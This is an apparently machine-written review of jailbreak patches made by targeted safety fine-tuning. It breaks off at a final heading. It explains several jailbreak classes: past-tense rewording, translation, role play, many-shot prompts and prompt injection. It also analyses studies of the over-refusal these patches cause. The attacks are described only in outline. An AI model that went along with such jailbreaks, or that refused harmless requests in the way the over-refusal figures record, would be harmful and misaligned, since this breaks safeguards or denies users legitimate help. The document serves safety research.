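# Side Effects of Patching Jailbreaks with Targeted Safety Fine-Tuning

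## What is a jailbreak patch, and what could it damage?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks that use the same technique to get past refusals form a class. For example, one class rewords the request in the past tense, and another translates it into a language in which the model refuses less reliably. Once a class is known, the developer can train the model a little further on examples from it until the model refuses those too. This extra training is called a patch.

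The word "patch" comes from software, where a programmer changes particular lines of a program and leaves the rest as they were. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the model's weights, the numbers used to compute every answer, so training the model to refuse some requests may alter its answers to others. The patched model may refuse more harmless requests, do ordinary work less well, or lose some of the safety behaviour it had before. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a remedy closer to a software patch, in which the vendor ships a short trained prefix for the model's input and the weights stay fixed.

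### How a chat model learns to refuse

A chat model begins as a base model, which the developer pretrains to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. This objective does not favour refusing. The developer then instruction-tunes the model, usually by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on prompts paired with good answers. Each training step makes those answers more probable, token by token. Safety training can use the same method with examples in which a refusal follows a harmful request.

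Developers often run instruction tuning and safety training together. The Olmo 3 models are a useful example because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) lists about 2.15 million SFT prompts for the chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, and about 110,000 of them (5%) come from safety datasets. Refusals make up an even smaller share, since one of those datasets, WildJailbreak, also contains harmless prompts. According to *AprielGuard* (2025), these prompts serve to limit over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

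Preference training follows. Here the developer collects two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses such comparisons to train a separate reward model, and then trains the chat model to score well with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. For a prompt x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, it minimises

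−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage, σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β a constant that governs how strongly the training holds the model near the frozen copy. The bracket compares how far training has raised the preferred answer with how far it has raised the rejected one. Only the difference counts, so both answers may become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. In a safety pair the refusal is the preferred answer to a harmful request. For a harmless request the developer can reverse the roles and make a needless refusal the rejected answer.

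The pairs can come from several sources. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the developers of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, sampled answers from 20 outside models and from OLMo 2's own intermediate versions, then had GPT-4o score them. Answers sampled from the model being trained are called on-policy data.

Many developers finish training with reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For Olmo 3 Instruct, this stage covered general chat, mathematics and code.

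Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured safety along this path for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They gave each version the harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench test set, took one answer per request and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge it. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests. Ettinger and colleagues had built Olmo 3 Instruct on a reasoning model that had already gone through SFT, and that model gave unsafe answers to 8.9%. Olmo 3 Instruct's own SFT lowered the rate to 3.0%, DPO raised it again, and after reinforcement learning it was 3.9%. Most of the drop in unsafe answers thus came with SFT, and later training reversed a little of it, though how much is uncertain. The stages differ in data as well as in method, and Ettinger and colleagues' own safety score, where higher is better, shows a different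 pattern. It was 89.5 before DPO and 89.9 after, then fell to 87.6 with reinforcement learning.

### Why gaps remain

No developer can list every harmful request in every wording, so the model has to generalise from a sample. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why this generalisation fails.

Some jailbreaks exploit what are called competing objectives. Training pushes a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and these jailbreaks set those goals against each other. For instance, a prompt may set up an elaborate role play in which a refusal would break with the user's instructions.

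The other is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model gains abilities in areas where it was never trained to refuse. For example, a model may have learned to read and answer questions in Swahili during pretraining, but if nearly all the harmful prompts in its safety training were in English, it may not refuse harmful requests in Swahili.

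Current models vary a great deal in whether translating a harmful request makes them more likely to answer it. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) translated 200 harmful English requests into 60 languages. They took one answer per prompt, used GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B as the judge, and computed the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The ASR for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct rose from 0.0% on the English originals to 13.7% on the translated versions. It barely changed for Qwen3.5-27B (0.5% to 0.4%) and fell for Llama-3.3-70B (13.0% to 5.3%). Their method also replaced the sensitive words in each request with alternatives, so the figures reflect both translation and rewording. Still, developers have reason to check that a model has a translation gap before trying to patch one.

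The distinction also matters for side effects. In principle, a patch suits mismatched generalization well because it supplies the missing examples. Competing objectives don't result from missing examples, so the patch has to shift the balance between following instructions and refusing, which would probably reduce helpfulness more.

Wei and colleagues found a possible side effect of such a patch in Claude v1.3, which Anthropic released in 2023 and had apparently trained against harmful role play. The researchers tested 32 harmful requests, with one answer each, and judged the answers by hand. Role-play jailbreaks that worked on GPT-4 almost always failed on Claude v1.3, but the model also refused a harmless control question under the same role-play prompts. Other jailbreaks still worked, and at least one of the 28 methods tried succeeded for each of the 32 requests. The refusal of the harmless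 question is only a hint of a side effect, because the researchers used a single control question and had no earlier version of the model for comparison.

### The steps of a patch

A patch starts with examples from users' conversations or from red teaming, in which people or programs attack the model on purpose. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that its automated red teaming had found a new class of prompt injections against the agent in its Atlas browser. Prompt injections are related to jailbreaks, but the hostile instructions are in the material the agent reads. OpenAI responded with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it. Fortune (2025) quoted the company's view that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and ITPro quoted its statement that it continuously trains updated agents, giving priority to the attacks that currently work. Patches therefore tend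 to come in series, and side effects too small to notice in one patch could add up.

A handful of examples is too few to train on, so the developer generates variants. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had a language model summarise the strategy behind an observed jailbreak and then apply it to other harmful requests, producing 1,000 variants per strategy. They used these variants to train an input filter and did not change the main model.

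The developer then pairs each variant with a refusal, either one stock sentence or a refusal written for that request, and mixes in ordinary conversations with helpful answers. Without these conversations, a model could fit the training data perfectly by refusing everything. Next, the developer fine-tunes the model and tests it on harmful requests that were not in the training data. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) followed these steps for requests reworded in the past tense.

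Variants of one request resemble each other closely, so if some are in the training data and others in the test, a good result may reflect memory of the request. Neuwinger and colleagues avoided this by using 2,000 original requests and everything derived from them for training, and 500 other requests for testing.

Along the way the developer makes several choices that may decide how large the side effects are:

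- **The share of refusals.** If most training examples end in a refusal, refusing becomes a good guess whatever the prompt.
- **The source of the harmless examples.** Chats about recipes teach the model to go on answering questions about recipes. They do little for a borderline benign prompt, a harmless request whose wording or topic resembles a harmful one. The origin of the answers may matter as well, because answers from another model also pull the patched model towards that model's style, which on-policy data avoids.
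- **The training method.** SFT shows the model only what to write, while DPO also shows it what to avoid. Either can update all the weights or use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Where the model has a weight matrix W, LoRA uses W + BA, with B and A so narrow that their product has low rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers in place of 16.8 million.
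- **The number of steps.** Too few leave the jailbreak working, and each further one can carry the weights further from where they started.

### Three claims and a clean test

The worries about patches become testable when one compares the same model before and after.

1. *More over-refusal.* The patched model refuses a larger share of harmless requests. The rise should be steepest for borderline benign prompts that resemble the patched class. For a translation patch, it should be steeper in the patched languages, whose harmful prompts and refusals were in the training data, than in held-out languages that appear only in the test.
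2. *Weaker ordinary performance.* The patched model scores lower on work unrelated to safety, such as mathematics, coding or factual questions.
3. *Weaker earlier safety behaviour.* The patched model gives harmful answers to requests that it used to refuse, whether someone asks them plainly or through a jailbreak class outside the patch. This would be a case of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learned behaviour through later training.

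Any of these can hold without the others, and a patch might even help outside its target, if refusals spread to neighbouring jailbreak classes.

A different unpatched model is a poor baseline for a patched one, because two models can have different weak spots even when they were trained on the same data in the same way. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same safety training to 75 small base models, twice each, with the training examples in a different order the second time. They then sampled 20 answers from each of the 150 resulting models to some 3,200 jailbreak prompts and used a classifier, WildGuard, to label the refusals. The prompt-by-prompt non-refusal rates of two models correlated at 0.984 when they shared a base model, and at 0.811 when their base models came from separate pretraining runs on the same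 data. The order of the examples accounted for 19% of the variation in how often the models broke overall, which is a good reason to repeat a patch several times before trusting a small effect.

The test should also change only one ingredient. In trials for the Olmo 3 recipe, Ettinger and colleagues added safety data to a basic SFT mix, and the average score over eight ordinary benchmarks fell from 29.0 to 27.0. Instruction following fell from 61.7 to 56.0, but adding mathematics data also cut that score, to 54.0, so the drop may not be specific to safety data. To attribute a loss to the refusals, a researcher needs a control copy of the model that gets the same amount of training on the same ordinary conversations, with harmless material in place of the refusals.

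Finally, a patch also needs testing on requests outside the patched class, and general benchmarks alone are too coarse for that. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested each repaired failure with 19 harmful variants and ten harmless neighbours, five built like the original request and five that reused its alarming words. The patches used activation steering, which changes the model's internal signals while it runs but not its weights. With one method, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.07 points on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and by 0.52 on a small Gemma model. The share of harmless neighbours that the models did not refuse, again judged by WildGuard, fell by 26.3 and 22.0 points. Fine-tuning may not produce drops of the same size, but it could also make a model refuse harmless neighbours without much change in its general benchmark scores.

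Few experiments on actual patches meet all these conditions, so much of the evidence comes from full safety-training runs. A full run spreads its refusals over many topics and wordings and, as with Olmo 3, may mix them with millions of other examples, whereas a patch may use only a few hundred examples, all built on one jailbreak technique. A full run can therefore show that refusal data can cause over-refusal or weaker performance, but it is a poor guide to how much a patch would cause. It provides less evidence about forgetting, because a run that starts from a base model has little earlier safety behaviour to lose.

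## How is over-refusal measured, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

Researchers measure over-refusal by asking a model the same harmless questions before and after a patch and comparing the share it refuses each time. The result depends on which questions they ask, how many they ask, whether the questions really are harmless, and what counts as a refusal. A poor choice on any of these can hide a real side effect or make one appear where none exists.

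### How the main tests work

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten harmless questions, each a single English sentence, with 25 for each of ten ways in which a harmless question can resemble a harmful one. Some use a word with a second, violent meaning, as in asking how to kill a Python process (a running program). Others ask about violence in video games, historical events or the private details of fictional characters. The test also includes 200 harmful counterparts, with the wording changed as little as possible, which expose models that do well on the harmless questions only because they refuse almost nothing. An early instruction-tuned Mistral model, for example, refused just four of the harmless questions, two of them only in part, but fully answered 64% of the harmful ones.

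XSTest is good at detecting one fault, which is reacting to an alarming word regardless of its meaning, but its total score can hide large differences between types of question. Meta's Llama 2 70B chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a harmless context such as a game, but only three of the 25 about the details of public figures and institutions. A patch against past-tense requests would most plausibly affect the 25 questions about historical events. If refusals there rose from none to five, the total refusal rate would rise by only two percentage points. Röttger and colleagues themselves warn that the test can reveal a model's weaknesses but not establish its strengths.

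JailbreakBench has 100 harmful and 100 harmless English prompts covering the same ten topics. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the harmful prompt asks for a guide to cheating in online exams and its harmless partner asks for a guide to getting an edge in them. OR-Bench (2024) is far larger, with roughly 80,000 English prompts that sound harmful but that a model should answer. Language models wrote and filtered these prompts, and about 1,000 of them form a harder subset. FalseReject (2025) is partly a training set, but it also has a human-annotated English test set with prompts on 44 safety topics.

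These English tests can't show whether a translation patch makes a model refuse more in the patched languages. MORBench is multilingual and uses harmless prompts close to the boundary between safe and unsafe requests. But as Neuwinger and colleagues point out, it leaves out low-resource languages, where a translation patch may be needed most.

Their own dataset, MSafeTemp, covers such languages with matched pairs of prompts. A language model replaces the harmful words in a request with labelled blanks, translates the rest of the sentence, and fills the blanks with harmful words for one version and harmless words for another. Because the two versions share a language and a sentence frame, a difference in refusals should come mainly from the words in the blanks. Another model separates the harmless versions that a chat model can safely answer in full from those where a good answer must withhold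 something. Neuwinger and colleagues measure over-refusal only on the first kind, since refusing the second kind isn't clearly a mistake. The 200 requests from their translation test yielded 29,598 prompts of the first kind across the 60 languages.

A model's score can vary widely from one of these tests to another. The table shows the share of harmless English prompts that each of four instruction-tuned models refused when Neuwinger and colleagues tested them, before any training on MSafeTemp.

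| Model | XSTest | JailbreakBench (harmless half) | OR-Bench | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4% | 5.0% | 4.6% | 6.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 3.2% | 9.0% | 52.5% | 10.3% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.0% | 13.0% | 82.6% | 20.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 4.0% | 25.0% | 83.2% | 33.0% |

Apertus-v1.5-8B and Llama-3.1-8B score similarly on XSTest, but Apertus refused five times as many of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts and 18 times as many from OR-Bench. A patch could therefore make a model refuse many other harmless requests without changing its XSTest score.

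### Why general benchmarks miss the problem

Some studies check for over-refusal by counting refusals on ordinary benchmarks. *Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) did this for several jailbreak defences and also ran XSTest. Its main model was LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which fills in many words of its answer in parallel instead of writing from left to right. The study used 180 items from each of three ordinary benchmarks, covering science questions, mathematics and programming, and another 180 from XSTest. WildGuard classified whether each response was a refusal.

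One of the defences, Self-Reminder, adds a safety reminder to each request. Another, RPO, adds text that its developers optimised against jailbreaks. On average, the model refused 0.93% of the ordinary items with Self-Reminder and 0.19% with RPO, so both defences looked nearly free of side effects. On XSTest, though, refusals rose from 22 out of 180 (12.22%) without a defence to 37 (20.56%) with Self-Reminder and 51 (28.33%) with RPO.

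Ordinary benchmark items rarely contain anything that sounds dangerous, so they seldom reveal whether a model has begun to over-refuse prompts that contain alarming words. The pattern varied between models. On Dream-7B, another diffusion model, RPO raised the refusal rate from 1.11% to 5.59% on ordinary items and from 28.33% to 57.97% on XSTest. Self-Reminder raised the rate to 2.62% on ordinary items and hardly changed it on XSTest.

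Both defences change the prompt and leave the weights alone, so these figures don't show how much over-refusal a patch causes. But they show the same weakness in general benchmarks that the MMLU scores in *PatchBench* do.

### Are the harmless prompts harmless?

Harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones can reveal more about a patch, but people are also more likely to disagree about their labels. Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety professionals to check their labels, using native or fluent speakers of each language. Across 15 completed questionnaires in 11 languages, the professionals endorsed 91.0% of the harmful labels but only 65.3% of the harmless ones.

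Raters didn't confirm the label in about a third of 300 judgments on prompts labelled harmless, but they called it wrong in only 19.0%. They were unsure in 12.3% and skipped the rest of that third. Many disputes concerned fictional or softened scenarios. The two Ukrainian raters agreed with each other on 27 of 40 prompts, while the two English raters agreed on 39 of 40. The study shows that the labels are uncertain, but with only one or two raters per language it is too small to establish precisely how many are wrong.

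OR-Bench has a similar problem. Neuwinger and colleagues' judge model classed about 20% of its prompts as harmful. If that is correct, a perfect model would refuse about 20% of OR-Bench, and a model that refused nothing would be answering harmful requests.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let h be the share of prompts that are really harmful, r the rate at which the model refuses those, and f its rate of refusing the prompts that really are harmless. The test then reports

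R = (1 − h) f + h r

although f is the quantity of interest. Suppose h is 20% and a model refuses 26% of the prompts. If it refuses all the mislabelled ones, its true over-refusal rate is (0.26 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 7.5%. If it refuses only half of them, the rate is 20%. The same test score can therefore come from a model with mild over-refusal or from one with a serious problem.

Labelling errors don't cancel out when the same test is used before and after a patch, because the patch is supposed to make the model refuse more harmful requests, including those mislabelled as harmless. If refusals of the mislabelled prompts rise from 50% to 90% and nothing else changes, the score goes up by eight points without any extra over-refusal. The simplest safeguard is for people to recheck the prompts that the patched model newly refuses, which are usually a small fraction of the test.

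Some labels also reflect policy choices. Röttger and colleagues labelled certain questions about violence in fiction as harmless, but they accept that a developer might reasonably refuse such questions to block simple jailbreaks that use a fictional setting. If a model refuses these questions after a patch against role-play jailbreaks, the developer may have knowingly accepted that side effect. The refusals still belong in the results because they affect users who wanted help with a story.

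### Counting refusals

The easiest way to count refusals is to search each answer for phrases such as "I cannot". A second language model can also judge the answers. Röttger and colleagues compared both methods with their own hand labels. For Llama 2 with its original instructions, they counted 59.6% of the answers to harmless questions as full or partial refusals, while keyword matching found 48.4% and GPT-4 as judge found 36.0%. When GPT-4 was the model under test, keyword matching overcounted, finding 13.2% against 8.4% by hand. One answer it wrongly counted was about how to dispose of a dead hamster and opened with a sympathetic "I'm sorry".

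Both automatic methods still ranked the models in the same order as the hand labels. That is enough to choose between models with very different refusal rates, but a patch may change the rate by only a few points. A patch can also change how a model words its refusals. If the training examples all use a stock sentence that is on the keyword list, the keyword search will find refusals it used to miss, and the refusal rate will seem to rise. A multilingual test also needs a reliable keyword list for every language.

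Newer judge models agree fairly well about refusals. Neuwinger and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B recheck 2,504 answers to harmless prompts that GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B had already judged, and the two gave the same verdict on 95% of them. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.90. Kappa fell to 0.75 when the researchers reweighted the sample to match the full set of answers. Agreement was lower in low-resource languages (0.84) than in high-resource ones (0.94). High agreement doesn't prove that either model is right, because both can make the same mistake.

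The definition of a refusal can matter more than the choice of judge. Some answers open with a warning or a refusal and then help anyway. Llama 2's refusal rate in the hand labels is 59.6% if these answers count as refusals and 38% if they don't. When Neuwinger and colleagues counted only full refusals, most of the over-refusal that safety SFT had seemed to cause under their judge's labels disappeared. A hedged answer is less of a problem for the user than a flat refusal, so studies should report the two separately.

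### Refusals and off-target answers

When a model knows a language poorly, it may misunderstand the question and write about something else, which is neither helping nor refusing. Akinode and colleagues call this deflection. For *TukaBench*, translators corrected machine translations of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts into seven African languages. *TukaBench* reports how eight models responded in English and six of those languages, with GPT-4.1 sorting the answers into help, refusal and deflection.

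GPT-4o answered 42 of the 100 harmless prompts in English and 27 in Yoruba. It explicitly refused fewer prompts in Yoruba (33%, against 45% in English) but deflected more (40%, against 13%). Counting every unanswered prompt as over-refusal would give a higher rate in Yoruba (73%, against 58%) and hide the drop in explicit refusals. DeepSeek-3.2 showed the same pattern in Amharic, where it refused 26% of the prompts and deflected 47%, compared with 48% and 11% in English.

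The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Reducing deflection requires improving the model's comprehension of the language, and making the model less cautious wouldn't help. A patch can also shift responses from one category to the other. If a model that used to misunderstand certain Yoruba prompts learned to refuse them, its refusal rate would rise even though users had lost no useful answers. A before-and-after comparison in a low-resource language therefore needs all three rates.

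The exact rates in *TukaBench* deserve some caution. Its eight models refused between 32% and 72% of the harmless English prompts, while the instruction-tuned models that Neuwinger and colleagues tested refused between 5% and 25% of the same prompts. The two groups tested different models, but their judges probably also differed in what they counted as a refusal. GPT-4.1 classed between 7% and 17% of the English answers as deflections, which is hard to attribute to poor comprehension in models this capable.

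Akinode and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with those of native speakers only for answers to harmful prompts. GPT-4.1 matched the majority verdict of three speakers 80% of the time in Swahili and 57% of the time in Amharic. All eight models deflected more often, on average, in the African languages than in English, so that pattern is more trustworthy than any single refusal rate.

### How much could be chance?

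Even with perfect labels and a perfect judge, a small test gives an imprecise result. Suppose a model refuses ten of 100 harmless prompts before a patch and 16 afterwards. If these came from two unrelated sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100 + 0.16 × 0.84 / 100) ≈ 0.047

or 4.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the true change could lie anywhere between a fall of three points and a rise of 15.

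A researcher who uses the same 100 prompts before and after the patch can judge its effect better by looking only at the prompts where the outcome changed. Suppose the patched model refuses eight prompts that it used to answer and answers two that it used to refuse. If the patch had no overall effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the six-point rise could easily be chance. If the model had instead refused six new prompts and answered none that it used to refuse, the rise would be the same size, but a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. Studies should therefore report the number of changes in each direction as well as the two refusal rates.

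More prompts help a lot. With 400 prompts and the same proportions, 32 changes would go one way and eight the other, which would happen by chance less than 0.1% of the time. But the extra prompts have to be independent. Twenty variants of one request provide less information than 20 separate requests, because a model that refuses one variant will often refuse the others. Neuwinger and colleagues allow for this by keeping all versions of a request together when they calculate their intervals. On one set of matched pairs, Apertus-8B refused 34.1% of the harmless English prompts (95% interval 25.0% to 43.5%). The average over all 44 languages was 12.5%, with a much narrower interval of 9.6% to 15.4%.

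Results for single languages are thus much less certain than the averages, and testing many languages adds a risk of false positives. Even if a patch did nothing, testing 60 languages separately at the usual 5% threshold would show a significant change in about three of them on average. A researcher who wants to claim that a patch harmed a particular language should therefore name that language before running the test or confirm the result on new prompts.

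## Does patching one kind of wording make a model refuse harmless requests?

Few researchers have patched a single jailbreak class and then counted refusals of harmless requests, and two such experiments had opposite results. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 3% of a set of borderline benign prompts before a patch against past-tense requests and up to 61% afterward. A Llama model refused fewer borderline benign prompts after a patch against many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant behaving badly.

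### The past-tense patch

Andriushchenko and Flammarion randomly split the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench into 50 for training and 50 for testing. They had each training request reworded in the past tense several times, producing 394 prompts, and paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train four copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo on these refusals, mixing in a different amount of ordinary conversation for each copy.

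To test a copy, they tried each held-out request 20 times, rewording it each time, and counted the attack as a success if any attempt got a harmful answer. GPT-4, Llama-3 70B and a rule-based program each judged the answers. They measured over-refusal on the 100 harmless JailbreakBench prompts, with Llama-3 8B as the judge.

| Refusals in the training data | Ordinary conversations (calculated) | Over-refusal | Past-tense ASR (GPT-4 / Llama-3 / rules) | Direct-request ASR (same judges) |
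|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | – | 3% | 74% / 47% / 73% | 0% / 0% / 5% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 6% | 24% / 10% / 38% | 2% / 0% / 12% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 22% | 0% / 0% / 2% | 0% / 0% / 6% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 32% | 2% / 0% / 2% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| 30% | 900 | 61% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

With GPT-4 as the judge, a 5% share of refusals was enough to stop every past-tense attack in the test. Larger shares brought no clear gain in safety, but over-refusal kept rising. At the smallest share, over-refusal rose from 3% to 6%, a difference of three prompts that could be chance. The rise to 22% at the 5% share is too large to be chance. Even if the 5% copy had answered all three prompts that the original refused, it would have refused 22 new ones, and a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time.

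The ASR figures are less precise. Each of the 50 test requests counts for two percentage points, so the 2% at the 10% share represents one successful attack. Zero successes out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The unpatched figures appear to come from all 100 requests, since 47% of 50 isn't a whole number, but that difference can't explain a fall from 74% to zero.

The 2% copy also answered slightly more of the harmful requests when they were worded directly. With GPT-4 as the judge, it answered one request out of 50, and with Llama-3 70B, none. The rule-based judge counted six out of 50, compared with five out of 100 for the unpatched model. These figures are too small to rule out chance, and the rise did not appear at the larger shares. A real increase is still plausible, because this copy trained on about 19,300 ordinary conversations and no refusals of direct requests.

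Andriushchenko and Flammarion consider the 2% copy a good compromise. They compare it with Llama-3 8B, which refused 19% of the harmless prompts and had a past-tense ASR of 27% with GPT-4 as the judge. The 2% copy refused 6% and had an ASR of 24%. That makes it a reasonable choice between the two models, but the comparison doesn't show what the patch changed.

The experiment leaves the cause of the over-refusal uncertain. The researchers kept the number of refusals at 394 and varied their share by changing the number of ordinary conversations. The 2% copy therefore trained on about 15 times as much data as the 30% copy. Its lower over-refusal could come from the smaller share of refusals, the much larger amount of helpful conversation, or both. The researchers also had no control copy trained only on ordinary conversations.

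The harmless prompts matched the harmful requests in topic but were not past-tense questions, so the rise in over-refusal shows that refusals spread beyond the patched wording to harmless requests on similar topics. The test did not measure how often the patched model refused harmless questions about the past, such as a student's question about how a historical fraud worked. The model could easily have refused those more often, because they share both the tense and the alarming topic of the training prompts.

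### Later tests on open models

GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest. In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) repeated the 5% and 30% mixes on four newer open models as a baseline for their method. They again made 20 attempts per request, used GPT-4.1 as the judge, and measured over-refusal on the hard subset of OR-Bench. Each cell in the table gives the rates for the unpatched model, the 5% mix and the 30% mix.

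| Model | Past-tense ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% → 21% → 3% | 28.9% → 50.8% → 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% → 47% → 0% | 12.9% → 38.8% → 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% → 0% → 0% | 70.5% → 89.0% → 94.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28% → 21% → 8% | 43.5% → 57.9% → 91.8% |

Over-refusal rose in all four models with both mixes. The 5% mix also gave a worse trade-off than it had for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qwen refused three times as many harmless prompts as before, yet its ASR barely fell. One possible reason is that the mix contained fewer refusals than the 394 in the original experiment. Park and colleagues used 1,000 examples in total for Llama and Qwen and 5,000 for the other two, so 5% was only 50 or 250 refusals.

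Labelling errors in OR-Bench can't fully explain the rise in over-refusal. If about 20% of its prompts are harmful, as Neuwinger and colleagues' judge suggested, refusing all of those instead of none would add only about 20 points. The 30% mix raised over-refusal by 24 to 86 points. The 5% mix raised it by 14 to 26 points, which is closer to what mislabelling could produce in theory. But the unpatched models already refused about 80% to 97% of a separate set of toxic requests, so they probably already refused many of the mislabelled prompts too.

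Andriushchenko and Flammarion changed the amount of ordinary conversation, while Park and colleagues changed the number of refusals and kept the total amount of data constant. Over-refusal rose with the share of refusals in both experiments, so the original result is less likely to have depended on GPT-3.5 Turbo or on the total amount of data.

The falls in ASR are harder to interpret because Park and colleagues drew both the training and test prompts from the same 100 JailbreakBench requests, so a patched model may have memorized some of them. All four models are also small and date from 2024, and no comparable result shows how strongly patching would affect a current frontier model.

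### The many-shot patch

Many-shot jailbreaking exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Users rely on this ability for harmless tasks, such as showing a model several product descriptions and asking for another in the same style. A patch that made the model ignore examples or refuse long prompts would stop the jailbreak but also interfere with these tasks.

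Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many Shot Jailbreaking*, a report from Anthropic, found that the attack grows stronger in a regular way as the number of examples n increases:

−E[log P(harmful answer)] = C n^(−α) + K

The left side is high when a harmful answer is unlikely. C sets its starting level, α sets how quickly it falls as examples are added, and K is a constant. If we ignore K and assume the attack starts to work when the left side falls to a level L, the attacker needs (C/L)^(1/α) examples. A patch that only raises C increases this number without making the attack impossible. For example, if α were 0.5, doubling C would quadruple the number.

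Anil and colleagues fine-tuned models against many-shot jailbreaking. They trained on harmless answers to attack prompts with up to ten examples and tested with up to 30. Supervised fine-tuning made harmful answers less likely when the prompt had few examples, but it left α, the rate at which the attack strengthens as examples are added, largely unchanged. Reinforcement learning had the same effect. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, concluded that this kind of fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak."

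SFT may also have made the model worse at learning from examples in the prompt. After enough SFT, examples of good answers no longer made further good answers more likely. Anil and colleagues offer a more benign explanation, which is that the model had already learned to give answers of that kind, so the examples had little further effect.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, had more success with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned all its weights on about 4,000 examples. The attack prompts contained between eight and 65 examples of either harmful answers or insults. Half of them marked the user's and assistant's turns with made-up labels, because an attacker may use these if a provider strips out the standard ones. Each prompt ended with the correct behaviour, either a refusal of a harmful question or, after insults, a polite and helpful answer. The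 rest of the data was ordinary conversations, some long, and number puzzles that the model could solve only by learning from examples in the prompt.

The patch worked at every length they tested. With 48 examples in the prompt and one answer per request, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 44% of the unpatched model's answers to harmful questions inappropriate, and 2% of the patched model's. The rate also fell on two sets of harmful questions from sources outside the training data, from 29% to 1% and from 21% to 4%.

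Ackerman and Panickssery checked for side effects in several ways:

- **Over-refusal.** On 200 harmless prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset, the patched model refused significantly fewer than the original. It also refused slightly more of 200 toxic prompts, though that difference could be chance. So the drop in over-refusal did not come from a general loss of caution.
- **Learning from examples.** The models had to work out from up to 64 examples how to label strings of ones and zeros as odd or even. Their scores were essentially the same before and after the patch.
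- **Answer quality.** The average score on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations, went from 7.85 to 7.73. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.57 to a rise of 0.33, so the test found no significant change but could have missed a modest loss.
- **Harmless long prompts.** After a long run of harmless questions and polite answers, Claude judged 99% of the patched model's replies appropriate, compared with 100% for the original.

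The last result is especially useful because these prompts have the same form as the attack, so a model that had learned to refuse any prompt containing a long series of exchanges would have failed this test.

Results on ordinary conversations were more mixed. Claude and GPT-4 preferred the original model's replies to the patched model's when asked which were more appropriate. On held-out conversations from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real users' chats with language models, Claude chose the original 53% of the time and the patched model 22%. The patched model used fewer lists and explained less. But both judges preferred its refusals because they addressed the particular request, while the original tended to give a short stock reply. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that more varied ordinary conversations in the training data would reduce the change in style.

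Ackerman and Panickssery credit the made-up labels for fine-tuning working better here than it did for Anil and colleagues at Anthropic. Without the labels, their patch did not generalise beyond its training data. The length of the training prompts may matter as well. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks as long as those in the test, while Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with at most ten examples and tested on attacks with three times as many. Longer prompts could still defeat the patched Llama model. From the remaining trend on one set of questions, Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that attacks might begin to work again at around 256 examples, which would take well over the 8,192 tokens they allowed.

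### Why did the two patches have different side effects?

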